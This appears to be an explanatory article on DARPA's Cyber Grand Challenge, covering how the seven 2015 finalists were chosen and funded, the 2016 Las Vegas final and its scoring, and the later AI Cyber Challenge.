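- DARPA had accepted the team's technical paper about its system;
- the team had a top-ranking score above zero;
- the team had successfully demonstrated its system to DARPA during a site visit.

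### How DARPA chose

The papers were due on 5 March 2015, three months before the qualifying event. Even the highest-scoring team could not advance without an accepted paper. DARPA wanted an overview of each system's tools and methods, not a full design. When a competitor asked whether the papers might be used in the contest to defeat the approaches they described, DARPA promised not to share them with the people who wrote the challenge programs.

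After the event, DARPA staff made site visits, travelling to a place in the United States that the team had chosen and bringing programs for its system to analyse. The team leader and the system had to be present, though some of the hardware could be elsewhere, which helped teams that rented computers. DARPA assessed how well the system analysed the programs, patched them, proved flaws in them and kept them working. The rules do not state the purpose of the visits, but DARPA presumably used them to check that teams had obeyed the ban on human help, because in June the systems had run on the teams' own hardware, out of DARPA's sight.

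DARPA did not say why the results took until July. The Verge attributed the wait to "more than a month of meticulous number-crunching", and the amount of testing makes that plausible. If all 28 teams had returned a patch for every program, running 1,000 tests on each patch would have meant almost 3.7 million tests. DARPA also had to run every team's proof against every team's patch, which meant up to 784 trials for each program, or nearly 99,000 for the 126 programs that counted. Because 15 systems failed early, the actual numbers must have been considerably lower. The site visits probably took up some of the five weeks too, since no team could receive an invitation without one.

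### The seven teams

The table gives each team's track and base from DARPA's 2015 announcement. The members are those listed in DARPA's *World's First All-Machine Hacking Tournament*, the programme for the 2016 final, and some teams had grown by then. DARPA described disekt as four people in 2015, but the programme lists nine.

| Team | Track | Base | Members in 2016 | System in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
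| CodeJitsu | Funded | Berkeley, California | 17 people from the University of California, Berkeley, Syracuse University and Cyberhaven | Galactica |
| ForAllSecure | Funded | Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania | 8 people from a company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers | Mayhem |
| TECHx | Funded | Charlottesville, Virginia | 10 people from GrammaTech and the University of Virginia | Xandra |
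| CSDS | Open | Moscow, Idaho | Jim Alves-Foss and Jia Song of the University of Idaho | Jima |
| DeepRed | Open | Arlington, Virginia | 11 engineers from Raytheon | Rubeus |
| disekt | Open | Athens, Georgia | 9 players of capture the flag | Crspy |
| Shellphish | Open | Santa Barbara, California | 12 people, led by Giovanni Vigna, from a hacking team founded at the University of California, Santa Barbara | Mechanical Phish |

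Several finalists built on long-running research. ForAllSecure's technology came from more than a decade of program analysis research at Carnegie Mellon. GrammaTech and the University of Virginia had developed PEASOUP, a tool that automatically hardens software of unknown origin. They had just finished a project for the US intelligence community's research agency when DARPA announced the contest, according to the University of Virginia's *U.Va. Computer Scientists Reach Finals of $4M Cybersecurity Competition*. CSDS, by contrast, was a professor and a postdoctoral researcher building their own tools.

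Three of the seven funded teams reached the final. If all seven competed in June, the other four finalists came from 21 open-track teams. Funding may have helped, but DARPA had picked the funded teams for the quality of their proposals, so they might have done better even without the money.

DARPA's announcement lists the finalists alphabetically within each track, without ranks or scores. DARPA also released a spreadsheet of scores, which Trail of Bits used in its analysis. A search found no copy of the spreadsheet, so the table omits the finalists' individual ranks and totals.

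According to Trail of Bits, the 106 points it had expected would have put it second. The winner therefore scored more than 106, and the runner-up scored no more than that, or about a fifth of the 504 points possible for patching and proving everything.

### Who received the $750,000

The sources disagree about the finalists' money. According to DARPA's announcement, each of the seven teams would receive $750,000 to help it prepare for the final. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Qualifying Event*, a later page in the contest's archive, repeats this in the past tense, and the University of Virginia's article about TECHx also repeats it. Both pages reuse the announcement's wording, so neither is independent confirmation.

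Under the rules of November 2014, each open-track finalist could expect $750,000 in cash. Funded teams could not win a prize at this stage, but DARPA would continue to pay those that became finalists under their existing contracts. Team Shellphish wrote that it received $750,000 because it had not been on the funded track.

The two versions are compatible if the announcement included contract payments. DARPA had planned two $750,000 phases for those contracts, and the second roughly covered the preparation for the final. Most likely, then, all seven teams received about $750,000, but only CSDS, DeepRed, disekt and Shellphish received it as a prize. The prizes would have totaled $3 million.

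The contract payments may not have been exactly $750,000. DARPA let applicants propose different payment terms and warned that the awards would depend on the proposals and on available funds. If DARPA paid the expected amounts, a funded finalist received about $1.5 million over the two phases, twice what an open-track finalist received. Half of that $1.5 million came before the qualifying event, while the open-track teams were funding their own work.

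The four funded teams that missed the final had no guarantee of further funding under the rules. They could still take part by joining a finalist, because DARPA allowed teams to combine after the qualifying event. Trail of Bits publicly offered its technology to any finalist that wanted a partner, but the programme for the final does not list the company with any team.

### Preparing for the final

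DARPA also offered the finalists computing hardware. A team could bring its own machines, if they fit in one standard equipment rack, or use a DARPA system with hundreds of processor cores. Teams that chose DARPA's hardware could develop on it in the months before the final. DARPA did not back up the disks, and it warned that it would not replace parts that failed during the contest.

For practice, DARPA ran an automated opponent, called the sparring partner, that connected to a team's system at unannounced times and started a game. The results did not count, and teams could help their systems. Shellphish found the sessions very useful for fixing problems in how its system communicated with the contest's servers. But DARPA had only one sparring partner for all seven teams, so a session usually lasted about half an hour, or five rounds. That was too short to test a system under heavy load,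 and Shellphish reported that several systems showed signs of overload in the final.

The practice games also let finalists see how DARPA measured the speed and memory use of their patches, which addressed the problem that had ruined Trail of Bits' score. Shellphish used most of its sessions for this. But DARPA kept the measuring software secret, and Shellphish found its own measurements so unreliable that it decided not to test its patches for performance during the final.

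Before the final, each system had to pass three trials within three weeks: running a program without disrupting it, protecting a program from a simulated opponent, and attacking a program on that opponent's machine. Teams received these programs in advance and could write the patches and attacks by hand, because the trials tested whether a system could operate in the contest, not whether it could analyse software.

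### The final event of August 2016

The final took place in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. The systems played for just over nine hours without human help, on computers cut off from outside networks. Lunge Technology counts 96 rounds. DARPA introduced and withdrew programs during the game, with at most 30 in play at once.

DARPA (2016) announced the audited results over the following three days:

| Place | Team | System | Prize |
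|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ForAllSecure | Mayhem | $2 million |
| 2 | TECHx | Xandra | $1 million |
| 3 | Shellphish | Mechanical Phish | $750,000 |

DARPA did not confirm third place until 7 August because it needed more time to verify the result. The announcement does not rank the other four teams.

The organisers of the DEF CON contest then invited Mayhem to play against the human teams. Walker had said that any finish other than last "would be shocking", and Mayhem came last.

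The results suggest that DARPA had chosen capable teams from both tracks, but they cannot show whether it chose the best seven, because no eliminated system played in the final. The placings also depended heavily on strategy. Shellphish wrote that Mechanical Phish made more successful attacks than any other system and lost fewer programs to attack, but that its strategy had lost it points.

### Why the two events are hard to compare

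The systems appear to have done much worse in the final, where they proved flaws in 20 of 82 programs, or 24 percent, compared with about 73 percent in the qualifying event. Chris Eagle, who helped design the scoring, gave the count for the final in the mailing-list discussion that Stortz joined in 2017. He added that in at least five of the 20 programs, the systems had proved flaws that the programs' authors had not intended. Most of the flaws were stack overflows, the kind found in CADET_00001.

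But the final required a much harder form of proof. In 2015 a system only had to crash the program. In 2016 it had to do one of two things:

- crash the program at an address that the contest's servers had specified, with a second specified value in one of the processor's registers (its small internal storage slots);
- read four consecutive bytes from a protected area of memory whose contents changed every time the program started.

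A line of 128 A's would have been enough to prove the flaw in CADET_00001 in 2015, but not in 2016, when the input had to overwrite the program's return address with the required one and also control a register. The crash represented an attack that runs the attacker's own code, and the memory reading represented the theft of a secret.

The attacks also had to work on opponents' machines, where the program might already be patched. Teams could no longer count on DARPA's equipment to make their proofs more reliable. The systems had less time, and the programs were harder.

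The patching results are also hard to compare, because the final's scoring gave the finalists less reason to patch. Price and colleagues dropped the attacks written by the programs' authors for the final, because those attacks were unlikely to work once the systems had changed the programs. An unpatched program, which would have scored zero in 2015, now scored 2 points in each round when no opponent attacked it successfully and 1 point when one did. Installing a patch took the program offline for a round, and it scored zero for that round.

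The figures below show the effect for a program that stays in play for ten rounds, assuming that patches work perfectly and that the team makes no successful attacks.

| What happens | Points over ten rounds |
|---|---|
| No patch and no successful attack | 20 |
| An early patch, whether or not anyone attacks | 18 |
| An attack in round 4, answered at once with a patch | 17 |
| Attacks from round 4 onwards and no patch | 13 |

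Patching early was therefore worthwhile only if an attack was likely. Since nobody proved a flaw in 62 of the 82 programs, Price and colleagues concluded that teams would have scored more by waiting for an attack before patching. They thought that reusing the program authors' attacks might have shown the patching ability the systems had displayed in 2015.

Some systems also made poor decisions about good patches. One restored the original versions of programs whose patches worked perfectly, because another program on the same machine was using so much processor time that everything appeared slow. In the final, unlike the qualifying event, opponents could download and study each other's patches. Encouragingly, Price and colleagues found no case in which a team exploited a flaw that another team's patch had introduced by accident.

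### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA returned to the problem with the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. It replaced the small invented programs of 2015 with real open-source software in which the organisers had planted flaws. Teams had the source code and built their systems around large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. DARPA again chose seven finalists, from 39 teams.

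Two of them had competed in 2015. Trail of Bits reached the final it had missed ten years earlier, and Shellphish qualified again and won $2 million for doing so, as Purdue University (2024) reported. In the final, the systems had to search more than 54 million lines of code, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*. By DARPA's count, they found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, and found another 18 that the organisers had not planted.

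DARPA awarded $8.5 million in prizes at DEF CON in August 2025. Team Atlanta won $4 million, Trail of Bits came second with $3 million and Theori third with $1.5 million. Team Atlanta's leader, Taesoo Kim, had competed in the 2016 final as a member of disekt.

By 2026, finding flaws no longer required a purpose-built system, although the survey *SoK* found that AI agents were still better at finding them than at repairing them.
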